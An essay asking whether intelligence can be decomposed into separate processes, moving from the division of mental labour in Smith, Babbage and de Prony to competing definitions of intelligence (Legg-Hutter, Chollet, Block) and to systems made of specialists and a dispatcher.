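# Can intelligence be decomposed into separate processes, and what does "intelligence" have to mean for that question to have an answer?

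## What did dividing labour do for manufacturing, and was mental work ever divided the same way?

To decompose a thing, here, means to describe it or build it as parts that each do a limited job, together with the connections between them. Clocks and car engines decompose easily. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all worked on whether thinking does, and they disagree partly because they have been asking different questions. Some want to know whether several workers can share a hard problem, some whether cleverness is one talent or a collection, and others what the mechanisms in the brain look like. "Intelligence" also has several meanings, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

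In the eighteenth century, workshops broke crafts into short, repetitive steps, gave the steps to different people, and made far more goods with the same number of workers. In the 1790s a French engineer divided arithmetic in the same way, deliberately copying the workshops. His project is a good place to start because he and his admirers recorded which work they divided and which they left whole.

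### Pins

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) described a small pin workshop he had seen. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, a fourth pointed it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Ten men, some of them doing two or three operations each, made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 apiece. Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. By his figures, the gain was between 240-fold and 4,800-fold. This slightly overstates the effect of dividing labour, because the workshop's men had practice and machinery and the untrained man had neither, though Smith thought the division of labour had created the trade and probably the machinery too.

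Adam Smith gave three causes for the gain in output from dividing labour: practice at a single operation, the time saved by not changing jobs, and the machines people invent when they give one simple step their whole attention. He used nail-making to show the effect of practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who made them occasionally could make up to a thousand. Boys who had only ever worked at making nails could each make more than 2,300.

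Smith also saw that some work is hard to divide. Ploughing, sowing and reaping happen in different seasons, so nobody can make a living from only one of them, and the same man often does them all. Smith thought philosophy could be divided, since it had already split into branches with their own specialists. But this divides philosophy by subject, and each philosopher still does all of his own thinking.

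Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first automatic calculating machines, believed that Smith had missed the most important cause. He argued in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that a craftsman who makes the whole article must have enough skill for its hardest step and enough strength for its heaviest. His employer pays for that skill and strength all day, even while the craftsman does work a child could do. If the employer divides the work, he can buy only as much skill as each step needs.

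Babbage calculated the saving from dividing labour in pin-making. A pound of pins took ten people about 7.7 hours of labour in total and cost just under 13 pence in wages. Daily earnings ranged from fourpence-halfpenny, for a boy who helped to make the heads, to six shillings (72 pence), for the man who whitened the pins with tin. More than half the hours went on fixing heads to pins, at fifteen pence a day. If the six-shilling man had done all the work at the same speed, the wages would have come to about 46 pence, or 3.6 times as much. (Babbage wrote three and three-quarter times, slightly more than his own table gives.) Because this calculation assumes equal speed, it leaves out the gains Smith described. Even if practice made nobody quicker, dividing the work would still save money, provided that people differ in what they can do and what they charge. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative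 Advantage and the Organization of Work*, connects this with an argument about human nature. Smith thought that differences in talent mostly come from the work people do, while Babbage's saving is available even if people are born with them.

### Logarithms made like pins

Gaspard de Prony took charge of the French national land survey in 1791 and with it the job of computing a vast new set of mathematical tables. The revolutionary government had gone over to decimal measures, and this included dividing the quarter-circle decimally, so the existing trigonometric tables were of no use. It also wanted logarithms for every whole number up to 200,000. (The logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give it. People who had to multiply large numbers by hand looked up the logarithms and added those instead.)

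De Prony recalled in *On the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometric Tables* (1824) that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the tables by the usual methods. Then he noticed a copy of Smith in a bookshop, opened it at the passage on the pin factory, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". He spent a few days in the country drawing up a plan. According to Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017), Smith's account of pins itself drew on French sources, including studies by the engineer Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, de Prony's mentor.

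The plan had three tiers. A handful of distinguished mathematicians at the top (four or five according to de Prony, five or six according to Babbage) chose the formulas. Below them, seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers. Everyone else added and subtracted. De Prony put the number of adders at "no less than seventy or eighty", Babbage at sixty to eighty, and Menabrea and Lovelace, in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine* (1842), at about eighty. The calculators filled in the top line of each hundred-line sheet, and the adders filled in the other ninety-nine, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. According to Babbage, nine in ten of the adders knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. The project produced about 2.3 million numbers in under two years, and at most one in a hundred came directly from a formula.

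People with so little arithmetic could compute logarithms because of a technique called the method of differences. Take the formula x² + x + 41, which Babbage later used to demonstrate a small calculating engine. Work out its first few values, subtract each from the next, and then subtract each of those differences from the next:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
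| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The last column is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the formula's value by 2x + 2, and that amount grows by 2 at each step. Adding 2 to the latest first difference, 8, gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives 71, which matches 5² + 5 + 41. Anyone who can add can therefore continue the table indefinitely without using the formula.

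The same trick works for any polynomial because, as Menabrea and Lovelace explain, if the highest power of x is m, the mth differences are all equal. Logarithms are not polynomials, and their differences never become exactly equal. But a polynomial matches them very closely over a short stretch, and de Prony's sheets had four or five columns of differences for them. Over a longer stretch the match gets worse, so the calculators had to supply fresh starting numbers at regular intervals. For logarithms the interval was two hundred, according to Babbage's letter to the chemist Humphry Davy (1822).

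Mistakes were easy to find. Two workshops did every calculation separately and compared results. The method also allows a check that Babbage described for his engine. Each entry depends on the ones above it, so a mistake carries down the column, and a supervisor who has worked out the last number on the page in advance need only check that one, though two mistakes could in principle cancel. De Prony noticed that the cleanest sheets tended to come from the adders with what he called "the most limited intelligence". In Babbage's version, the adders who knew only the two operations made fewer mistakes than those who knew more arithmetic. Neither man gave counts, so this is an overseer's impression, but Babbage's version is believable because the job didn't require an understanding of logarithms, and adders who had it might have been tempted to use it.

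### What Babbage concluded, and the part nobody divided

The tables convinced Babbage that the division of labour applies "with equal success to mental as to mechanical operations", as he wrote in a chapter he first called *On the Division of Mental Labour*. In both cases the employer gets "precisely that quantity of skill and knowledge which is required". In mental work, this meant no longer paying an accomplished mathematician to do sums. The adders' work had become so routine that Babbage proposed to give it to a machine. He told Davy that with his engine, twelve people could do what had taken ninety-six.

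The saving came almost entirely from the bottom tier. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) states that the engine mechanised only the adders' work. Babbage also expected to cut the mathematicians to one or two, but only because de Prony's team had already found and published the formulas.

Inventing the plan was the one job that nobody had divided. The mathematicians had to find the way of writing a function that many people could most easily compute. Several of them worked on this, but neither de Prony nor Babbage describes breaking it into steps or giving part of it to someone who did not understand the rest. Babbage compares their role to that of a man about to build a cotton mill, who finds the right machinery "by his own genius, or through the aid of his friends" and only then hires engineers and workers. Menabrea and Lovelace were content with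 this arrangement. They wrote that mathematical work has a mechanical part, which follows invariable laws and can go to a machine, and another part that needs reasoning and stays with the intellect.

Daston thinks the seven or eight calculators in the middle deserve more attention than they usually get. They broke a difficult formula down into thousands of additions, a talent she calls "analytical intelligence". Dividing the arithmetic mostly moved the need for skilled thought into the work of dividing it. The same happened in manufacturing. Langlois observes that on Henry Ford's assembly line, designing the process had itself become a job for specialists.

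People divided mental work on a large scale in the 1790s, and it went very well for the parts that already had a procedure. De Prony's project had three other advantages. The interface between the tiers, meaning everything that one passes to another, was tiny, since a row of numbers went down and a filled sheet came back. The people doing the adding never needed to know what a number was for. And a supervisor could check a sheet with much less work than it would take to redo it. Some mental work has none of these advantages, such as finding out why a patient is ill or planning a military campaign. Modern experiments that give each person or program one small piece of a reasoning problem largely test how much the lack of these advantages matters.

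### Many hands, or different hands

De Prony divided the work in two ways at once. Each tier specialised in a different kind of work. The seventy or so adders, who made up most of his workforce, also worked in parallel, doing the same kind of work on different sheets.

People can work in parallel with hardly any specialisation. From 1767 onwards, Nevil Maskelyne, the British Astronomer Royal, sent instructions and printed forms to people all over the country, who calculated tables for the *Nautical Almanac* at home. Daston notes that each of them calculated a whole month of the moon's positions, or of the tides, from beginning to end. Another person calculated the same month separately, and a third compared the two. This got the almanac out sooner, but the work required no less skill, because each person had to be able to do the whole calculation.

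Specialisation reduces what each person has to know but makes people depend on one another. In Langlois's terms, workers turn from substitutes into complements. One of de Prony's adders could take over another's sheets, but if the calculators had stopped work, all the adders would soon have been idle. The difference matters when the work is thinking, because ten people may solve a problem faster than one only by trying ten approaches at the same time, each using a whole mind. That would be no evidence that reasoning has parts.

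### The price of putting the pieces back together

When work is divided, workers have to hand things over and explain them, they misunderstand each other, they wait, and somebody has to fit the results together. The time, effort and errors this adds are called coordination costs. Smith had said that the size of the market limits how finely people specialise, since a village cannot keep a full-time maker of pin-heads in work. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that in modern economies coordination costs more often set the limit.

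Their model is simple. Let n be the number of specialists in a team, each taking an equal share of the tasks. Net output per person is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is what each member produces, which rises with n because narrower jobs make people better at them, and C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. H stands for general knowledge. The best team size is the one at which a further specialist would add as much to C as to B. If C did not grow with the team, the team should expand until it took in everyone in the market, which is Smith's case. If specialising brought no benefit, everyone should work alone. In between, a team should stop growing while there are still people available to hire. More general knowledge raises the gain from specialising and pushes the best size up, and this is how Becker and Murphy account for the growth of specialties in medicine and engineering.

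Several of the paper's examples come from mental work. Most paediatricians do not specialise in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. A historian who studied only a few years would know them better than anyone, but would have to keep checking with whoever studied the years on either side. These are illustrations rather than measurements. The model also assumes that every task depends on every other to the same degree, which is harmless in economics but much less so here. It can be used to work out how many parts to divide the work into, but not where to divide it. Where to divide is most of the historian's problem, because some parts of the work depend on each other very little. According to the paper, historians need to coordinate much less if they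 take longer and more self-contained periods.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, offered an account of where such places come from. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on his idea, explains that a system is fully decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of what its parts would do independently. Few interesting systems are fully decomposable. Simon's weaker notion is the near-decomposable system, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Course notes on Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* describe the interactions between parts as "weak but not negligible". A company is a familiar example, since people in one department deal with each other all day and with other departments now and then.

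Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a parable to explain why so many things have this shape. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. When he is interrupted, he loses at most the unit he is working on.

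Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through a whole watch without one with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has 111 units to complete (100 small ones, 10 larger, and the watch itself), but he finishes any given unit undisturbed about nine times in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would need some 4,000 times as long per watch. He had combined his figures wrongly, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains to students at MIT. Getting the kth part on takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, where p is the chance of interruption, and before each of those tries the watchmaker has to have the previous k − 1 parts in place. Adding this up gives an expected

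(1/p) × [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1]

steps for an assembly of k parts. For Tempus, with k = 1,000, that comes to about 2.3 million steps. For Hora it is about 10.6 steps per unit, or 1,174 in all. The true ratio is therefore about 1,973, half of Simon's figure and still enormous.

Another of Simon's examples, also in the course notes, is closer to thinking. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar has to try half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average. But if the safe is faulty and clicks whenever any one dial is at its right setting, he can work on one dial at a time, with about fifty tries for each and five hundred altogether. The faulty safe is easy to open because he can check part of the answer before he has the rest, as de Prony's supervisors could by checking a single sheet.

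Simon gave a good reason to expect that complex things that developed bit by bit will often have semi-independent parts, but a particular system may be an exception. Saltzer gives the weather as an example. Meteorologists model it in levels because that makes the calculations manageable, but he doubts that the weather is really organised that way. He also warns that the right division can be very hard to pick out among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, objects to the word "weakly". He argues that connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear, so a small influence may have a large effect and nobody can tell in general which connections are safe to ignore. I think this is the more serious worry about dividing up thinking. A stray remark is a weak interaction by any ordinary measure of how much information is exchanged, yet it can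 change a person's mind about everything else they know on a subject.

### Splitting the task, the ability or the mechanism

So far, "splitting mental work" has meant splitting a task. It can also mean two other things, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. Cooking dinner for six can illustrate all three. The soup, roast and pudding must all be ready at the right time.

Splitting the task means sharing out the work, for example by having one person cook the soup and another the roast. They will need a timetable and an agreement about who uses the oven when. Whether splitting the task is a good idea depends on the dinner and the kitchen.

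Splitting the ability means asking whether being a good cook is one capacity or several. You would find out by testing many cooks on seasoning, knife work and timing, and seeing whether the same people do well at all of them.

Splitting the mechanism means asking which separate processes go on inside a single cook. The process that judges the salt may be separate from the one that keeps track of time. If a heavy cold ruined the cook's seasoning but didn't affect their timing, that would be some evidence that the two are separate.

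Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Five cooks who are each good at everything can share the work of making a dinner, so a divisible task does not require divisible talent. Cooks' scores for tasting and timing might rise and fall together because the good cooks trained in good restaurants, even if the two skills rely on separate mental processes. And a cook who makes the entire dinner alone has not split the task, however his mind works.

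De Prony split up a task, but each of his adders still had a complete human mind, including the parts that the sums didn't require. His tables are therefore no evidence about whether mathematical ability is one thing or many, or about how a brain adds. Babbage's engine goes further, because its wheels added with nothing else attached. This proves that a mechanism for adding can exist without the rest of a mind, but leaves open whether people have one like it and whether adding of this sort counts as intelligence. Menabrea and Lovelace wrote that even the much more ambitious engine Babbage planned next was "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton".

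## What can "intelligence" mean, and which meanings let the question be answered?

Menabrea and Lovelace evidently did not use "thinking" to mean getting sums right. Someone who did would have called Babbage's engine highly intelligent, and could have cited it as an example of intelligence built out of wheels.

People who argue about whether intelligence has parts use the word in at least five senses. Some of these senses settle the question by definition, while others require evidence from brains or machines.

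### Doing well in many environments

Some researchers count a thing as intelligent if it succeeds at a lot of different jobs, however it manages it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula that applies equally to a person, a fly or a program. They call anything that observes, acts and collects rewards an agent. An environment is whatever the agent is dealing with, such as a maze or a game of chess, and it supplies the observations and the rewards. The intelligence of an agent is

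Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

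There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't give them all equal weight. They gave simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of being intelligent. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but the examiner will mark 58 wrong. With simple environments weighted heavily, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average than one that doesn't.

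Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against the world champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it performs superbly in one fairly complex environment but is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

Because Legg and Hutter's measure is a sum, one can always divide an agent's score into the portions earned at chess, in mazes, and so on, but this doesn't show whether the agent itself has parts. The measure puts no limits on how the agent works inside, so a high-scoring agent could be one undivided learner or a group of separate processes. Finding out whether such groups can score well requires building one or proving a theorem about them, and finding out whether a particular high-scoring agent is such a group requires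 examining its internal workings.

One kind of committee does score poorly under these weights. If it consists of a thousand specialists, each of which earns the full reward in a different environment with a 20-bit description and nothing anywhere else, it scores about 0.001, even if the right specialist always takes charge. One trick that earns the full reward in a single environment with a 5-bit description scores 0.031, more than thirty times as much. An agent therefore gains far more from picking up simple regularities wherever they occur than from having many elaborate special skills.

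The measure also has technical problems. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any real test has to use an approximation. The length of an environment's shortest description also depends on which computer runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But those bits are in the exponent, so a change that adds ten bits to one environment and none to another shifts their relative weight about a thousandfold. If two specialists are each good at a different handful of jobs, the choice of computer may decide which one counts as more intelligent. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence on the computer as a problem. It also lists the problem that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

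### Learning fast

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) summarises it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before. Chollet accounts for what the system knew at the start and how much practice it has had. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at bridge, one after ten evenings and the other after a thousand. The one who took ten evenings is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

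On this definition, intelligence is whatever produces a person's skills, so the question is whether learning divides into separate processes. Even if the finished skills are separate from one another, that has no bearing on whether intelligence has parts. There might be one general learning process for bridge, Portuguese and bicycle repair alike, or several processes with different specialities.

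Chollet's definition is compatible with either one learning process or several, so which is correct is an empirical question. If people's speed at picking up languages didn't predict their speed at picking up card games, that would be evidence for several. An injury that slowed one kind of learning and spared the rest would be better evidence, because it would bear directly on the mechanism. Any such test has to control for what people already knew, because a Spanish speaker's quick progress in Portuguese shows very little about how well they learn.

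### A profile of abilities

Mental testers often report several scores for each person. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became standard, thought earlier tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and were unfair to people such as those who were deaf or tested in a second language. According to Legg and Hutter's survey, he wanted each person to receive a profile across the areas tested as well as an overall IQ. The modern Stanford-Binet test covers five areas: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory.

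Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, applied the same approach to machines. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine with a person's range of abilities. They list ten abilities and give each a tenth of the total marks.

If intelligence is the profile, then it has parts by definition. It has five if you use the Stanford-Binet and ten if you use Hendrycks's list. The test-makers chose where to divide it and could have made fewer or more divisions, so their divisions don't show that intelligence is made up of separate processes.

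Some real questions remain once the list is fixed. One is whether scores on its items vary separately from person to person or mostly rise and fall together, as they would if a single general factor influenced them all. Another is whether separate mechanisms produce them. Two items might share all their mechanisms, and a single item might need a dozen largely unrelated ones. "Knowledge" may be an item of the second kind, since it covers both what a word means and what happened in 1789.

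### The right kind of works inside

Other people think that good performance is not enough, and that a thing has to produce it in the right way to be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument for this. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not how intelligent one person is compared with another.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. He asks us to consider every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, within an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, the number of these strings is finite too. He imagines a large team of clever programmers picking out all the strings that make a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they write them in the character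 of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then put the collection on tape.

The machine is then very simple. A person types a sentence. The machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

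By the conversational standard, this machine is as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who has no idea how to play chess but plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so that they are really playing each other.

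Block doesn't require intelligent things to be built like us. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing behaviour, looking it up, doesn't count as intelligent. He says the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he would like to be able to say more about what this richness is.

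Not everyone accepts Block's argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply in a philosophy journal, agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its inner processes. Legg and Hutter reply to Block that an agent which does well in a huge range of environments has an amazing ability, and that they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table".

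Whether Block's view allows intelligence to have parts depends on what the missing richness turns out to be. If it means one central reasoner with access to everything the thinker knows, then no collection of separate processes could be intelligent, by definition. But it could also turn out to be something that a collection of separate processes can have. De los Riscos and colleagues, who want a mathematical language for comparing designs for general AI, start from the idea that every agent is a system of components that turns perceptions into actions, so anything that fits their scheme has parts from the outset. They describe a design by its components and the permitted connections between them. In their example of a car assembly line, the wheels can't go on before the axle, but either a worker or a robot may tighten the bolts.

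They also use the example of a doctor who observes a patient, decides on a treatment, gives it, and evaluates the result. This is a fair description of a doctor's working day, but it doesn't explain how the doctor thinks. Nearly all the thinking happens in deciding on the treatment, and the example doesn't break that step into parts.

### Whatever makes a mind do better

People also use "intelligence" for whatever makes a mind better. The economist Robin Hanson parodied this usage in a blog post, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to improve himself, which helps him improve the theory, until he can improve everything in sight. Nobody worries about this, because a better cup of tea and a better lawnmower don't get their betterness from a common source. Hanson suspects that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would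 be similar, and wouldn't give anyone great power even if it existed. He was arguing against the idea that a machine might rapidly improve its own intelligence, the subject of his long dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is set out in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

The parody goes too far if Hanson meant it to show that nothing general underlies mental performance. A larger working memory, for example, might help with algebra, crosswords and planning a holiday. Whether it does is a factual question that comparing minds with lawnmowers can't answer. But working memory, unlike betterness, is a mechanism that experimenters can look for.

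*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends loose words of this kind. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and that he has a better grip. It doesn't require a mysterious essence of Strength. On this view, a concept is a bundle of useful correlations. That is a good reason to keep using the word "intelligence", but it doesn't make the question about parts answerable. If "more intelligent" just means "does better", there is nothing specific to decompose until someone says which tasks are meant.

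### What becomes of the question

| What "intelligence" means | Does it have parts? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Success across many environments | Empirical. The definition leaves the inner workings open | Build agents from separate parts, compare them with undivided agents that have the same resources, and look inside the ones that do well |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Empirical | Find out whether fast learners in one field are fast in others, and whether damage can slow one kind of learning alone |
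| A profile of abilities | True by definition that there are several abilities. Empirical whether they are independent or have separate machinery | See how far the scores vary separately, and whether injuries affect them one at a time |
| A particular kind of inner organisation | Undefined until someone names the organisation, and then often true or false by definition | Argument about the definition. Inspection can only show which systems fit it |
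| Whatever makes a mind do better | Undefined | Nothing, until someone says better at what |

Block's machine is a useful test of the table because its mechanism is so easy to separate into parts. If you removed half the tape, the conversations on the other half would run exactly as before. No entry affects any other, so the machine is very close to fully decomposable in Simon's terms. If sensible conversation is all that intelligence requires, then Block has described an intelligent thing made of an enormous number of tiny, independent parts, and intelligence can be decomposed.

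The answer is worthless because the tape would be too large. If the person at the keyboard chooses among only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, and an hour holds thirty turns, the tape must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. By common estimates, the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, so this is not an objection to his argument. But anyone who asks whether intelligence can be made of simple independent parts has to limit the number of parts.

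Chollet's definition treats the machine differently because it takes account of what a system starts with. Judged by its replies alone, the machine could look like a fast learner. If you taught it the rules of a new card game at the start of the hour, it could be playing well by the end, provided that its programmers had foreseen that conversation. Only someone who knew what was on the tape beforehand could tell that it had acquired nothing. Testing for intelligence in Chollet's sense therefore requires some information about a system's history as well as its answers.

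### Two specialists and a dispatcher

A more practical machine contains two specialists, a chess program and a program that translates between Russian and English. A third program, the dispatcher, examines each input and sends it to one of them. The machine can do two very different things, but each specialist can do only one. Where does the extra generality come from?

If the user sends chess positions as diagrams and Russian as text, the dispatcher only has to distinguish images from text, which requires no knowledge of chess or Russian. The machine has a wider range than any of its parts, but only in the trivial sense that a baker and a chemist together sell more kinds of goods than either does alone.

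A dispatcher can seem clever while understanding nothing. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist. It looks for key words, which Weizenbaum ranked in advance. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", the program gives one of its stock replies about fathers, because "father" ranks above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private, but Block considers it totally without intelligence.

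Under Legg and Hutter's measure, there is a limit to what a dispatcher can score by choosing between two specialists. Suppose a machine's dispatcher looks at the first input, hands the entire job to one specialist, and never interferes again. Every reward the machine collects is then one that the chosen specialist would have collected by itself. So in any environment, the machine's expected reward is at most the sum of the two specialists' expected rewards. Each environment has the same weight for all three, so the machine's total score can't exceed the sum of the specialists' scores.

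To beat that ceiling, the machine has to succeed at jobs that neither specialist can do alone. Suppose a letter in Russian describes a chess position in words and asks for White's best move, to be given in Russian. The translator doesn't know the move, and the chess program can't read the letter. Between them they have the necessary knowledge, but something has to recognize that the letter contains a chess problem, have it translated, set up the position, and send the answer back through the translator. If the engineers foresaw such letters and fixed these steps in advance, then they did the general thinking, much as de Prony's mathematicians did it for the adders. If the dispatcher works out the steps itself for a kind of letter that nobody foresaw, then the dispatcher is doing the general thinking.

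In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, wonders whether very different intelligences can be joined together as easily as he had assumed when he pictured a general AI as a network of specialists. A reader replied that computer scientists already know how to combine experts. The weighted majority algorithm gives each expert a vote and reduces the weight of those that turn out to be wrong. It needs no understanding of the subject, but the experts must all answer the same question, and somebody must eventually find out the right answer. The response was that a program for social life and a program for predicting the stock market don't answer the same question, and nobody knows what they should pass to each other.

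A good example from that discussion is Columbus planning his expedition. He has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships, and testing the crew. A specialist can advise him on each of these. But an extra week at court is a week away from the ships, and whether it's worth it depends on how bad the ships are and how much repairs would cost. Making these trade-offs is most of the planner's job, and it falls outside every specialist's field.

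Another reader suggested that the closest thing to a general-intelligence module might be a module for acquiring skills, which would not be generally intelligent by itself but could produce specialists as they were needed. This would make Chollet's kind of intelligence a component. One could test the two-specialist machine by giving it a third kind of job, such as reading X-rays. If it can't do the job until an engineer installs an X-ray program, then the engineer did the learning. If it builds or trains its own specialist, that ability must come from somewhere in the machine, and one can find out where by replacing the dispatcher and the old specialists one at a time.

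The example of Jones and his two grandmasters shows that a judgment of chess ability depends on who counts as part of the system. Jones alone is just copying moves, while the group of three contains superb chess players, though Jones adds nothing to their chess. People who argue about whether a system of specialists is "really" general sometimes disagree only about what counts as part of the system.

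### When neither mind is the more intelligent

Armstrong also describes a toy world, with invented numbers, that has three separate kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. He assumes that a mind with a very low score on any one of them would lose out to a more balanced mind, so he defines a mind's power as the product of its three scores. He then supposes that three rather different minds would take the same effort to build.

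| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Good at two things | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 5 |

The specialist is more powerful than the generalist, even though multiplying scores is supposed to favour balance, because its strength in one area more than makes up for its weakness elsewhere. If power depended on the lowest score, as it might in a world where enemies always attack the weak point, the generalist would be more powerful.

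We can rank two minds by intelligence without choosing a rule for combining their scores only when one does at least as well as the other on all three scales. No two of these minds meet that condition. A mind at (30, 30, 30) is more intelligent than one at (10, 10, 10) under any rule that counts higher scores for more. Whether a mind at (10, 10, 10) is more intelligent than one at (100, 5, 5) depends on the rule, and the rule depends on what the minds have to do. Two people could agree about every score in the table and still disagree about which mind was the most intelligent, and no further fact would settle the disagreement.

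Legg and Hutter's formula always gives a ranking, but it does so by using weights fixed in advance to combine results into one score. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities, so a machine with full marks in nine and none in the tenth gets 90 per cent, whereas under Armstrong's rule it would get zero.

The more strongly people's abilities are correlated, the easier it is to rank them. A reader in Armstrong's discussion compares this with sport. Someone who weighs 500 pounds will probably lose to someone who weighs 150 at tennis, sprinting, football and most other games, so it makes some sense to call the lighter person more athletic, though another reader thought the heavier one would win at wrestling. Ranking Olympic athletes this way makes much less sense, because their body shapes vary widely and each shape suits a particular event. Armstrong points out that the correlation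 between different human abilities need not hold in artificial minds. Ranking machines by intelligence might therefore work very badly, even if it works tolerably well for schoolchildren.

In the toy world, Armstrong also supposes that a social specialist at (100, 5, 5) and a spatial one at (5, 100, 5) interfere with each other so much that combining them yields only (21, 21, 5). The combination has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of either specialist alone. Without any loss, it would have been (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The specialists are the same in both cases, so the difference, a factor of more than twenty, comes entirely from how well they connect. These figures are made up and can't be used to estimate the loss in a real system, but they show that knowing everything about the parts isn't enough to know how well the whole will perform.

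### Making the question answerable

Anyone who asks whether intelligence can be decomposed should therefore first say whether they want to split a task, an ability or a mechanism. The size of the parts matters as much. The answer is trivially yes if the parts can be as small and as numerous as you like, as Block's tape shows, and also if they can be as big as you like. A reader of Armstrong's essay observed that a narrow tool becomes part of a general intelligence when combined with a human being, but the human being was already a general intelligence. A decomposition is only interesting if every part is much less capable than the whole.

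The answer also depends on how independent the parts must be. Requiring complete independence would rule out everything except a lookup table, while allowing unlimited communication would let almost anything count as a system of parts. One could limit how much information the parts exchange, or cut the connections between them and measure how much worse the whole performs. The second test would catch short but important messages, which a limit on quantity could miss.

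Finally, we have to decide what the separate processes must be able to do once they are recombined. Matching an undivided mind is much easier on a fixed list of familiar jobs than on unforeseen ones, and easier still with unlimited time and money. A system that sends each job to a specialist can cover any finite list if it has enough specialists, so unfamiliar jobs are usually a better test of it.

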